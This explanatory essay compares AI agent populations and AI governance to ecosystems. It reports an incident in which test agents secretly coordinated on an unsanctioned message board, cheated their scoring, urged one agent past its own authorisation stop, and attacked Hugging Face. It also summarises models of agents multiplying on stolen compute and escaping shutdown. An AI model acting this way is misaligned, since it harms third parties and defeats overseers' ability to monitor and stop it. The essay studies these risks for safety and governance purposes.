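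A model of population growth needs members whose numbers rise and fall at a rate that depends partly on what the members do. They usually live on something that can run short, such as food, and they affect one another by competing, cooperating or eating each other. Natural selection also requires members to differ in ways they pass on. If somebody decides how many members there will be and what each of them does, the population is more like a farm than an ecosystem.

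A population can meet some of these conditions without the others. Identical clones can boom and crash, but they cannot evolve resistance to a poison, because no clone is harder to kill than the rest. A population of AI agents could likewise grow out of control without evolving.

### Current deployments

Most teams of agents do not grow and shrink as ecological populations do. *Agentic Hives* (Garnier, 2026) observes that the popular software for building such teams fixes the number and roles of the agents in advance, for example one planner, one coder and one reviewer. This is becoming less true. According to *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), developers now train some leading models to hand parts of a task to subagents. In September 2026, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Even in these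 cases, the developer sets the budget, and the agents stop when the developer stops paying.

Garnier proposes a system in which the population of agents actually varies. Each type of agent multiplies as long as one more of that type would add more value than it costs, and dwindles when it would add less. He proves that such a population can settle into an equilibrium or, under other conditions, cycle. Even so, a central program allots the computing power, which makes the system more like a farm than a wild ecosystem. His proof that the equilibrium is efficient also assumes that this program has full information.

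Agents easily meet the conditions of scarcity and interaction. Every agent uses processor time that somebody pays for, and agents on a team read each other's output.

Inherited variation is harder to find, because thousands of agents may run on one set of weights. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) look for it among families of models instead. Developers copy a successful model by deploying it widely or training new models on its output. Training introduces differences, and the families compete for computing power, capital and attention. This amounts to selection, but for now people do most of the selecting, as breeders do.

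Selection would be more dangerous if AI systems reproduced by themselves, according to a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covered in TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*. Any imperfect attempt to limit such systems' reproduction would favour the ones that escaped the limit. The study distinguishes these future systems from current ones that learn from fixed data. An older TIME essay says AI systems could evolve faster than fruit flies, in which scientists have seen meaningful change in fewer than ten generations. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) also lists selection pressures among seven risk factors for groups of agents.

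Agents can also pass on differences through text, without any change to their weights. One agent leaves a note, another reads it and does the same, and the habit spreads, whether or not it is a good one. Suppose three of ten agents follow one convention and seven follow another that is equally good. Every minute, an agent picked at random copies another. Eventually all ten will follow the same convention, and there is a 30 percent chance that it will be the one that began with three. Tanaka has studied this kind of change in language models under the name "memetic drift". If drift is strong, agreement among many agents is weak evidence that they are right.

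Ordinary deployments are furthest from meeting the last condition, because a single company can usually decide how many of its agents run and for how long.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents accidentally came much closer to meeting these conditions. OpenAI was testing several models on difficult cybersecurity tasks and launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Three outside researchers, two from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at the company investigating what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate through an unsanctioned message board. In five days these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of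 the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents therefore looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. Many had already got the right answers by cheating, but they believed the program would also check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

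OpenAI calls the group an "ecosystem", and in some respects the word fits. The agents divided up the work and offered each other help. One became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random had received assignments that could be traced back to it. Resources were scarce too. Agents with little budget left took on experiments that might ruin their own tasks but would give the others information. On 4 July, before this board existed, agents had used the shared service they relied on so heavily that it stopped working.

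Goals and habits spread through the messages. One agent stopped because it judged the next step unauthorised. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on. At the height of the attack, 533 agents were active on the board, and more than 90 percent of them quickly joined in. A few refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data.

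Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, during training. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service for security reasons, which happened to erase the message board, but by 8 July agents had made a new one. The rebuild had not changed the models' weights or the impossible tasks. OpenAI thinks the habit began when models it had trained to cooperate on shared tasks also started cooperating in situations where they were supposed to work alone.

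The comparison with an ecosystem is weaker for population size. OpenAI launched every agent, and Wijk and colleagues found that the number on the board rose as the company launched more and fell as runs ended. By the morning of 12 July, the runs of all the main coordinators they had identified had ended, and activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. The agents increased the number taking part only by recruiting others that were already running.

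Some experts think a hive is a better comparison. In *What is an "AI swarm"?*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger told CBS News that a swarm of agents is like a bee colony, which might even be "one single mind". The agents that risked their own tasks for the group fit this comparison, but those that refused, or blocked one another's work, do not. The distinction matters for control because a developer can change all the agents in a hive of identical agents at once by retraining the model behind them, whereas the species in an ecosystem adapt separately.

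The incident is limited evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use, because these agents ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found that the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT could make the models over a hundred times less likely to compromise computer infrastructure in the same test. The outside researchers focused on a single week and did not check OpenAI's report. But CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* describes another group of OpenAI agents, which had started a board in May on an obscure German wiki, where researchers found roughly 18,000 messages.

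### A threshold for growth

The agents in July could recruit others but depended on OpenAI to launch them. Crawley and Tanaka ask what would happen if agents could secretly start more agents, for instance on stolen computing power. They begin with agents that work separately. Let *N* be the number of agents and τ the average length of an attempt to add more. Each attempt succeeds with probability *q*. A success adds κ agents on average, and in the same period the population loses a fraction μ of its members, because their budgets run out or somebody shuts them down. Then

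τ d*N*/d*t* = *N*(κ*q* − μ)

The population grows if κ*q* is greater than μ and shrinks if κ*q* is less than μ. Its size doesn't affect whether it grows or shrinks, because doubling the number of agents doubles both gains and losses.

Cooperation changes this. If all the agents work on one attempt together, its chance of success, *p*(*N*), can rise with their number:

τ d*N*/d*t* = *N*[κ*p*(*N*) − μ]

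The population now grows only if *p*(*N*) exceeds μ/κ, which Crawley and Tanaka call p_crit. A small group may fall short of this value while a larger group of the same agents exceeds it.

Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee. In 1932, he and E. S. Bowen reported that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. The effect is strong when a population below some critical size dies out, and weak when animals merely do better in larger groups.

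To find the critical size, Crawley and Tanaka need a formula for *p*(*N*). They treat an attempt as a search through branching possibilities, which the agents divide among themselves. Searching one level deeper multiplies the work, but resolves only a constant fraction of the remaining failures. The result is

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success rate of a group of N_ref agents that somebody has tested, and β measures how much cooperation helps. Doubling the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting *p*(*N*) equal to p_crit gives the threshold:

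N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

In the illustrative case, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 0.10. Growth requires a rate of 0.20, and β is 0.035. The fraction in brackets is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and 1/β is about 28.6. Raising 1.125 to that power gives 28.9, so the threshold is 16 × 28.9, or about 463 agents.

The table shows the same case with κ = 1, so a success doubles the population, and with a fifth of the agents lost each period.

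| Agents | Chance of success | Average gain per period | Loss per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 15.6% | 15.6 | 20 |
| 463 | 20.0% | 93 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | 221 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | 2,816 | 2,000 |

A laboratory that only tested populations of up to 100 agents would see them all die out, and would conclude that larger populations die out too.

The threshold is very sensitive to β. Doubling β to 0.07 halves the exponent 1/β, which reduces 28.9 to its square root, about 5.4. The threshold then drops to about 86 agents, although the test with 16 agents would have given the same result.

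### What the model assumes

Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and do not claim that any current population is near a threshold. Nobody has measured κ, μ or *p*(*N*) for real agents that try to increase their own numbers.

In the model, κ stays constant, so agents never run out of computers to use, which can hold only up to a point. A large population also loses the same fraction of its members as a small one, although a large one may be easier to detect. This second assumption matters a great deal in the illustrative case, because the chance of success rises from 20 to only 28 percent as the population grows from 463 to 10,000, and reaching 50 percent would take more than 300 million agents. If losses rose a little faster than the chance of success, the population would never take off.

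Cooperation is also not always beneficial. The basic model assumes that a group's useful work is proportional to its size, but Crawley and Tanaka also try versions in which it is not. If work grows only as *N* to the power 0.72, because agents duplicate each other's efforts, the threshold in their example rises from 463 to about 1,714. If communication becomes a bottleneck, so that extra agents eventually add almost nothing, the threshold may be around 550, but there is no threshold when β is below about 0.026. In a version where crowding makes large groups less productive, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow.

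The equation also follows the average population, which can be misleading when a single attempt decides the whole population's outcome. In the table's example, a population of 1,000 grows to 1,800 in 22 percent of periods and shrinks to 800 in the other 78 percent. The average is 1,021, but a population with ordinary luck will shrink, because gains are too rare to make up for the repeated losses. A population with ordinary luck grows only if it has more than about 7,800 agents. The average and typical outcomes are closer when the population changes in smaller steps. If a success adds 10 percent and each period removes 2 percent, growth becomes typical at about 615 agents.

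### Experiments on groups of agents

Several experiments support the idea that larger groups of agents are more capable, though none measures the kind of success the model depends on. The largest that Crawley and Tanaka cite, by Zhan and colleagues, used up to 1,024 agents to reproduce software. Each doubling of the number of agents increased success by about the same amount.

Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to results OpenAI published for one, four and 16 copies of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on two tests. On a test of finding hard-to-find information on the web, β was between 0.11 and 0.33, depending on how much reasoning the agents did, so doubling the group removed about 8 to 20 percent of the remaining failures. On a test of exploiting known software flaws, β was between 0.025 and 0.069, so doubling the group removed only about 2 to 5 percent.

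The security test is closer to what the model describes, but it leaves the threshold very uncertain. If the other numbers in the illustrative case stay the same, the threshold is about 1,800 agents for a β of 0.025 and about 88 for a β of 0.069. Each fit also uses only three group sizes, and Crawley and Tanaka warn against extending the curves to larger populations.

There is also evidence in the other direction. *Capable Language Models Can Outgrow the Benefits of Collaboration* (Kim et al., 2026) is cited as a reason to consider the costs of coordination. In OpenAI's tests, 16 agents wrote only about four to seven times as much text as one agent, so each wrote less on average than an agent working alone.

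Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group of agents in the July incident reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For example, agents arranged to send information back to the board after their own runs had ended. But the incident had no comparison group, so it can't be used to estimate β.

### Testing whole populations

Based on their model, Crawley and Tanaka recommend two practices to developers. "Ecological red teaming" means testing whether a population could increase its own numbers, as well as what a fixed group can do. "Population pacing" means deploying larger populations gradually, in controlled environments, and measuring how ability changes with size. Developers would need to re-estimate the threshold for each new generation of models, since more capable agents lower it.

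OpenAI has deployed about 10,000 agents at once, but its published results on security tasks cover groups of at most 16.

Such tests would be expensive. Suppose a laboratory wanted to know whether β was 0.035 or 0.07 in the illustrative case, and enlarged its test from 16 agents to 64. The group would succeed 14 percent of the time under one value and 18 percent under the other. Distinguishing the two with reasonable confidence would take about 300 trials, or about 19,000 agent runs, and the laboratory would still be quite uncertain about populations of 1,000.

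Testing whether large populations of AI agents can spread could also be dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a security test in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. A laboratory that runs population tests has to be more confident in its containment than OpenAI had reason to be in July.

### Rogue agents as an invasive species

In the TIME article *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, Perrigo (2026) takes the Hugging Face attack as a sign that an AI escape could be coming and uses invasive species to understand the risk. The comparison fits agents that can start more agents. An agent population that could find its own computing power would not need its developer's help, just as cats on the Kerguelen Islands needed no further help from the people who brought them.

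The comparison implies a policy of preventing invasions. National Geographic's *Invasive species, explained* says that established invaders are extremely difficult to eradicate. When prevention fails, a quick response can still work. In the early 2000s, officials in Washington State found the citrus long-horned beetle in a shipment of bonsai trees from Korea and stopped its spread by cutting selected trees, using pesticides and educating the public.

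The agents in July were not established in this sense, because they stopped when their runs ended. An established population would be more like an invader on the mainland than one on an island, because the internet has no boundary that could keep new agents out.

An Allee effect would make agents easier to remove than the rabbits on Macquarie Island, where hunters had to find every last one. If a population of agents can grow only by cooperating, people need only reduce it below the size required for growth, and it will then tend to dwindle on its own. But if a single agent becomes capable enough to add agents faster than they are lost, one survivor would be enough to restart the population.

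Agents also differ from most invasive species in the resources they need. Rabbits eat grass that nobody guards, while a large model needs powerful processors whose owners pay for the electricity and may notice unauthorized use. This makes it harder for agents to spread, but criminals already mine cryptocurrency on hijacked computers, so owners do not always notice.

Other differences make agents harder to manage than animals. In July, some of the agents read the research paper that described their test and changed their strategy because of it, which no animal could do. Agents can also share a discovery with the whole population within minutes, whereas animals usually need generations to spread a useful trait. An ecologist's estimate of how fast an invasive species spreads would therefore be a poor guide to agents.

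### Turning the agents off

The strongest reason to doubt that agents will behave like an ecosystem is that people can turn most of them off. Most agents are copies of a few models and run on a few companies' computers. A provider can stop every agent on its servers at once, which a ranger can't do with the rabbits on an island.

In Crawley and Tanaka's model, shutting agents down raises μ, the fraction lost in each period, and this can be very effective. In the case with a threshold of 463 agents, raising losses from 20 to 30 percent per period increases the threshold to about 21,000. If losses reach κ, no population of any size can grow.

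The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published before the July attack, found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, among other things.

But a provider can use its off switch only if it knows that something is wrong. An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board in late May. The leaders who responded to the outage in early July did not realise how significant this was. The alert that led OpenAI to the attack came on 19 July, about a week after agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time during those weeks. Matt Chessen of the research organisation RAND told CBS News that such swarms' capabilities already exceed people's ability to monitor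 them.

OpenAI has tried to close this gap. It says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

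Politicians have concentrated on the ability to shut models down. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced on 23 July. It would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. Developers would also have to report certain serious events, but only those outside structured testing, so an attack like the one in July, which began in a test, might go unreported.

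The switch also works only on a provider's own computers. If 2,000 agents were spread evenly over five companies and one company stopped its share, 1,600 would remain, well above a threshold of 463. Agents that run on stolen computing power or published weights may have no provider who can stop them. A company may also hesitate to turn off a model that many businesses rely on.

Most agents are copies of a few models. This helps by leaving selection little inherited variation to act on, but it also means that the agents share weaknesses. More than 90 percent of the agents on the board joined the attack once it was under way, and a more varied population might have included more that refused.

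Lo and Zhao examine whether dependence on people could itself keep AI systems helpful. They compare two kinds of agent, one that spends some of its resources helping people and one that spends everything on making more copies of itself. Because copies of a model share weights and infrastructure, one failure can affect them all, and people may then choose to restore the ones that had been useful.

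Suppose a helpful agent leaves two copies in a normal period and a selfish one leaves three. In one period in five, a shared failure occurs. People then restore the helpful agents but few of the selfish ones, so a helpful agent leaves one copy and a selfish one leaves 0.1 on average. Over many periods, an entirely selfish family grows by about 52 percent per period and an entirely helpful one by about 74 percent. A family with half of each grows by about 85 percent, because it does fairly well in both kinds of period. Selection therefore favours a good deal of helpfulness, even though helpful agents leave fewer copies than selfish ones in most periods.

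Helpful agents keep their advantage only if people can tell which agents were helpful. If people restore helpful and selfish agents equally, the selfish ones do better in normal periods and no worse after a failure, so selection favours them. Lo and Zhao show that the advantage also disappears once AI systems can restore themselves well enough. As long as AI systems cannot restore themselves, a shrinking human population makes them more vulnerable too, and in the model this keeps them from driving the human population to zero.

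Population growth can make agents less dependent on people even if no agent becomes more capable. People who can restore 1,000 agents after a failure can rescue every member of a population of 1,000, but only a tenth of a population of 10,000. Each agent then has less to gain from having been helpful. Lo and Zhao find that if AI systems can keep growing without human help, this dilution can eventually remove the advantage of helping people.

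## AI systems and society as one adaptive system

Steinhardt's point that a deployed model forms feedback loops with its surroundings suggests comparing ecosystems to a larger system made up of AI and everyone who uses, sells or regulates it. A provider that stops every agent on its servers still has little control over the customers, competitors and regulators who have adjusted to those agents. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that AI systems and the settings in which people use them have typical properties of complex systems, including feedback loops and failures that spread from one part to another.

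On this view, attempts at control become part of the environment that everyone adapts to. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, describes firms that try to escape a regulation by reorganising how they make decisions, or by dividing a system into modules so that no part crosses a legal threshold. For instance, if a law covers software that rejects job applicants, a vendor can sell software that only ranks them and leave a person to reject the lowest-ranked applicants. Paz's own data are about engineering students, who plan their courses around the rules of their degree. These data make it plausible that firms behave this way but don't show how common it is.

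Some feedback between AI systems and society dies out and some grows, so saying only that society adapts to AI is too vague. Researchers have studied two feedback loops closely enough to work out when each outcome occurs.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative because they influence the outcome they predict. Companies usually respond to the resulting errors by retraining the model on new data.

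Suppose 5 percent of a group of borrowers would default if the bank charged nothing extra for risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises the actual default rate by half a point because the bank charges more interest. The bank first predicts 5 percent, and 7.5 percent default. It retrains the model and predicts 7.5 percent, and 8.75 percent default. The predictions eventually settle at 10 percent, where they match the outcome. The model would then pass a test of its accuracy, although the bank's interest rates cause half of the defaults. If each predicted point added 1.2 points to the default rate instead, the predictions would go from 5 to 11 to 18.2 percent and keep climbing.

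Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles if small changes in the model have small enough effects on the data and the loss is shaped roughly like a smooth bowl. If either condition fails, retraining may never settle. Neural networks generally don't have bowl-shaped losses, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining them will settle.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that the loop can settle even when a model has more influence on the outcome than anything else does. One of his examples is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently. Suppose that

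watch time = 0.1 × quality + 0.9 × predicted watch time

and that a video's quality is worth 10 minutes, but the platform first predicts 20. The next model predicts 19 and the one after that 18.1. The excess shrinks by a tenth each time, so after 22 rounds it is under a minute. Quality wins because it pushes in the same direction in every round.

If the 0.9 were 1.1, the predictions would grow without limit. Hardt's remedy is to penalize large predictions. With a moderate penalty, the prediction for this video settles at about 1.1 minutes, and the prediction for a video twice as good settles at about 2.2. Both predictions are far too low, but the better video still ranks higher.

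That ranking is safe only if display affects all videos equally. Suppose video A has a quality of 10 and the model's influence on its watch time is 0.5, while video B has a quality of 8 and an influence of 0.8. Without a penalty, A settles at 2 minutes and B at 4. The worse video stays on top permanently, and the model's prediction for it is accurate. Hardt notes that when influence varies, the stable result need not be proportional to quality.

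The best measurements come from the housing market. The American property website Zillow publishes an estimated value, the Zestimate, for about 104 million homes. Sellers look at the estimate when they choose an asking price, and Zillow uses asking and sale prices to estimate the value of other homes. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2022) tracks homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. Nicer houses could have both higher estimates and higher prices, so to isolate the effect of the estimates, the researchers used three dates in 2019 when Zillow changed its algorithm and the estimates jumped for reasons unrelated to the market.

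When Zillow's estimate was 1 percent higher, the asking price rose by 0.733 percent. After listing, a further 1 percent increase in the estimate raised the sale price by 0.081 percent for a given asking price. Because both effects are below one, an error should shrink each time it passes from estimates to prices and back. If Zillow copied asking prices fully into its estimates for similar homes, an error of 20 percent would fall to 14.7 percent after one round and 4.2 percent after five. If the effect on asking prices were 1.05, the error would grow to 25.5 percent after five rounds.

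In the researchers' fuller simulation, an average error of 20 percent disappeared after about 60 simulated weeks. They call this short-lived, but it could still affect people who buy a house during that time. They then looked for the same pattern in real data by comparing neighbourhoods where the first weeks of the COVID-19 emergency had pushed prices unexpectedly up with those where prices had been pushed unexpectedly down. In mid-2020, asking prices in the two groups differed by 4 to 5 percent. By the end of the year the estimated gap was about 2 percent and no longer statistically significant, but the data were too noisy to exclude a gap of several percent. Fu and colleagues also warn that people may be more careful when they buy a house than when they choose a video.

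People sometimes influence a model deliberately. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the term "adversarial feedback loop" for cases where people react to a model's decisions and so influence its later ones, as when applicants learn which words a screening program scores highly. The result from Zillow may not apply to these cases, because house prices are harder to fake than a CV.

### Training on the output of earlier models

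Language models write a growing share of the text on the web, and developers train new models on web text. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on generated text degenerate and are especially likely to lose rare content, an effect known as model collapse.

Suppose a phrase appears once in every 1,000 passages that people write, and a developer trains each new model only on 1,000 passages written by the previous model. The chance that the phrase is missing from the first set is 0.999^1000, or 37 percent. Once it is missing, no later model can learn it. The chance that it vanishes within ten generations is about 84 percent, even if every model copies its training data perfectly.

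Later work found that real data can prevent this. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers add generated text to the old data instead of replacing it. Every phrase in the original human text then stays in the training data. New human text can also bring back a lost phrase. If 100 of every 1,000 passages come from people, the phrase has about a 10 percent chance of returning in each generation.

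Hardt works out how quickly real data can correct a model that starts with an error. His theory is simplest when developers discard the old data each time. If a share λ of the next training set comes from the current model and the rest comes from people, then

new error = λ × old error

The table gives the share of the original error that remains. In the last row, each generation adds a batch as large as the original pool.

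| Real data in each new batch | Old data | Error left after 10 generations | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Discarded | 100% | 100% |
| Always 10% | Discarded | 35% | 0.003% |
| 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on | Discarded | 9% | 1% |
| 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on | Discarded | 29% | 29% |
| Always 10% | Kept | 81% | 66% |

Real data can make up a shrinking share of the training data and still eventually remove an initial error, but not if that share halves with each round of training. Keeping all the data from earlier rounds makes correction very slow, because the old mistakes are kept along with the old facts. A developer who starts from good human text has less reason to worry, since there is no initial error to correct.

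The model in the first row doesn't collapse, even though models trained only on their own output are expected to, because Hardt assumes unlimited data. Each model therefore copies the last one exactly, without the sampling errors that cause collapse. His result explains how real data pulls a model back, but not how much real data a developer with a finite training set needs.

Synthetic data can also be useful. Kolt and colleagues note that it was central to reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. In mathematics, developers can check a generated answer before training on it, and the check adds information that the model didn't supply.

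Developers can also keep an archive of text from before language models were common, which works rather like a checkpoint. Few ecosystem managers have such a remedy. But the archive contains nothing about later events, and new human text may not be independent of the models. Kolt and colleagues cite evidence that people paid to label training data pass some of the work to AI, and that writing with an opinionated model influences people's views. In the equations, the human source is fixed, so developers can return to it. If people come to write more like the models they use, preserving all their new writing could still fail to restore the earlier variety.

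### Why more connections can make a system unstable

These loops involve one model or one line of models, whereas a society contains many firms and AI systems that affect one another. In 1972, the ecologist Robert May showed that a randomly connected community becomes less stable as it gains links. Ecologists had once expected the opposite. In 1959, Evelyn Hutchinson wrote that a community became more stable as its food web gained links, and believed there was a formal proof.

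May considered *S* species at equilibrium, each of which would return there by itself if someone disturbed it. Let *x*ᵢ be the distance of species *i* from its equilibrium. Then

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = −*x*ᵢ + Σ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

The term −*x*ᵢ is the species' own tendency to return, and each *a*ᵢⱼ is the effect of another species *j*. A share *C* of the possible effects are present. Their signs are random, and their typical size is σ. Each species therefore feels about *SC* others. Some push it up and some push it down, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of their number. For a large community, the tendency to return wins if

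σ√(*SC*) < 1

With 100 species and σ = 0.3, connecting a tenth of the possible pairs gives 0.3 × √10, or 0.95, and a disturbance dies away. Connecting a fifth gives 0.3 × √20, or 1.34, and almost any small disturbance grows. The species themselves are unchanged, and each would still be stable alone.

Real food webs are not random, and May's result led ecologists to look for arrangements that let a complex community persist, such as compartments with few links between them. His condition applies only to small disturbances near an equilibrium. The condition is a reason to ask how AI systems, firms and public services are connected, but nobody has measured the equivalent of *C* or σ for them.

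### Banks as an ecosystem

Finance is a test of whether such ideas can help people manage a system they made. A 2006 study by the US National Academy of Sciences and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought ecology and finance together. May, Levin and Sugihara (2008) summarised the study in *Complex systems*, published earlier in the year that the banking system nearly collapsed. They argued that ecologists and financial regulators both need to identify the conditions under which a seemingly stable system is ready to flip into a worse state.

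May then wrote *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (Haldane and May, 2011) with Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England. The paper starts from the stability condition, but instability has different causes in its model of banks. Each bank lends to other banks, holds outside assets such as mortgages, and has capital, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. When a bank loses more than its capital, it fails, and the banks that lent to it share the remaining loss.

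Suppose every bank has 100 in assets, of which 80 are outside assets and 20 are loans to other banks, and has capital of 3. One bank loses a fifth of its outside assets, or 16, which exceeds its capital by 13. If it borrowed from four banks, each loses 3.25 and fails too, but if it borrowed from five, each loses 2.6 and survives. Here an extra connection makes the system safer, the opposite of what May's condition suggests. Haldane and May accept this, but add that when losses do spread through a well-connected system, more banks fail.

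They consider falling prices a more important danger. A failing bank sells its assets quickly, which lowers the price of similar assets everywhere. In the example, a 4 percent fall costs every bank 3.2, which is more than its capital, regardless of which banks have lent to each other. Banks that fear this may also stop lending, which forces others to stop. Neither process weakens as it spreads. Before the crisis, a common method of pricing complex financial contracts assumed that trading them did not affect how the market behaved, so it left out the kind of loop that Perdomo and colleagues later studied in machine learning.

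Haldane and May also warn against banks all holding the same assets. In their example, five banks each hold a different asset, and each asset independently has a 1 percent chance of ruining its owner. All five banks then fail together once in 10 billion cases. If every bank instead spreads its money over all five assets, joint failure becomes 26 times as likely but is still extremely rare, and each bank's own risk falls from 1 percent to almost nothing. The example shows that individual safety and variety can conflict, but it is not a strong argument for preferring variety. A regulator would need to know how real assets move together.

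In the same issue of *Nature*, the physicist Neil Johnson called this approach potentially dangerous. He argued that policy drawn from such a simple model is unreliable because the conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions. The economist Thomas Lux was more favourable and thought the similarities between markets and ecosystems were real. According to *Discover*, May replied that bankers could learn simple lessons from nature.

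Johnson's objection applies well to connections, because whether they spread losses harmlessly or ruinously depends on the assumption used. It applies less well to capital. If the banks in the example have capital of 4 instead of 3, the four lenders survive the first failure, and every bank survives the 4 percent fall in prices. Because more capital helps in both cases, recommending it is safer than recommending a measure that depends on a single model.

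Haldane and May themselves list differences between ecosystems and financial systems. Today's ecosystems have survived a very long evolution, while modern finance is recent. Governments also rescue banks they consider too big to fail, so selection often favours the largest banks over the fittest.

Regulators raised requirements for capital and for assets that banks can sell quickly. They also required extra capital from the largest and most connected banks, which makes sense mainly as protection for the whole system. It is hard to credit ecology with these changes, because Haldane and May say that higher requirements were already the cornerstone of the international agenda and offer a new reason for them. In a keynote talk, May compared the compartments in ecosystems to the Glass-Steagall legislation, which separated ordinary banking from investment banking in 1933, so legislators had the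 idea about forty years before his stability condition.

Ecological ideas did reach people with power over banks. Finextra reports that Haldane, then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, compared containing the SARS epidemic with limiting financial contagion. The borrowed ideas seem to have helped most by shifting attention from the safety of each bank to the safety of the banking system as a whole. To go further, researchers had to replace species with balance sheets and work out the causes again.

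### Three proposals for governing AI

Kolt and colleagues want to repeat this kind of borrowing for AI, though they draw on complex systems in general. Their three proposals depend on ecology to different extents.

They first ask governments to be able to act early and on a large scale. They mainly compare this to pandemics, where closing a border works best before anyone knows how bad the disease is. If a fault in an automated trading tool affects 100 firms and the number doubles every week, regulators who act after two weeks face 400 affected firms, and those who wait eight weeks face 25,600. If the number rose by 100 a week instead, they would face 300 firms after two weeks and 900 after eight, so waiting for evidence would be less risky.

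This argument needs only the arithmetic of growth, not any fact about ecology. Whether it applies depends on how the harm spreads. A population of agents that can start more agents might grow in this way. Harm from the flattering version of GPT-4o did not, because OpenAI released it to everyone almost at once. Acting at scale is also difficult because, as Kolt and colleagues expect, people cannot check enough AI systems by hand, so regulators may need automated checks. But models tend to share mistakes with the models they grade, so an automated regulator could miss the same fault everywhere.

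The second proposal, adaptive rules, does come from environmental management. Kolt and colleagues want institutions to keep collecting information and use it to revise their rules, while keeping their broader goals. They find that existing frameworks allow some revision. The US standards agency NIST calls its AI risk framework a "living document", and the European Union can amend parts of its AI Act without passing a new one. None of the frameworks they compare specifies what information would lead to a change. Kolt and colleagues consider this partly an advantage, because nobody can write a rule for every contingency.

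Legislators could have thought of review clauses without ecology, but ecology adds practical experience. Much of it is discouraging, since most attempts at adaptive management never ran a real experiment. Adaptive management has lasted at Kruger National Park, where managers tie action to limits they set in advance. That is a reason to be more wary of open-ended rules than Kolt and colleagues are, because an agency that never says what would lead it to change a rule can always put off the change.

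A rule can also change for reasons unrelated to evidence. Kolt and colleagues list a president's power to modify or revoke an executive order among the mechanisms of adaptation. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI in January 2025, about fifteen months after his predecessor signed it. The policy was flexible, but a change of president does not provide feedback about how well an order worked.

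Last, Kolt and colleagues suggest that regulators should need less evidence of risk to act where harm could spread quickly through connected systems. For example, a regulator might tighten a safety standard after interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, instead of waiting for the final report. They connect this proposal with the precautionary principle, which supports acting before there is conclusive evidence of a risk. Critics say that following the principle means giving up too many benefits of new technology.

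Put simply, acting early is worthwhile if

chance that the danger is real × cost of waiting if it is > cost of acting early

Suppose acting early causes a loss of 2 units. Because the harm multiplies, waiting causes a loss of 40 if the danger is real. Acting early then breaks even at a 5 percent chance of danger. If waiting would cause a loss of only 4, it breaks even at 50 percent. Environmental law made the precautionary principle familiar, but this is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning and doesn't depend on any fact about ecosystems.

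A system's complexity alone isn't enough to determine how likely it is to fail catastrophically or how much harm waiting would do. A regulator who assumed that every connected system could fail this way would intervene constantly, even though feedback sometimes corrects itself, as it did in the Zillow loop. Kolt and colleagues say that future work must examine particular settings before anyone can apply such thresholds. They ask how closely an AI system is connected to others, which is a useful starting point. A system that works in a closed environment probably poses less severe risks than one that runs part of the water supply.

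### People can be consulted

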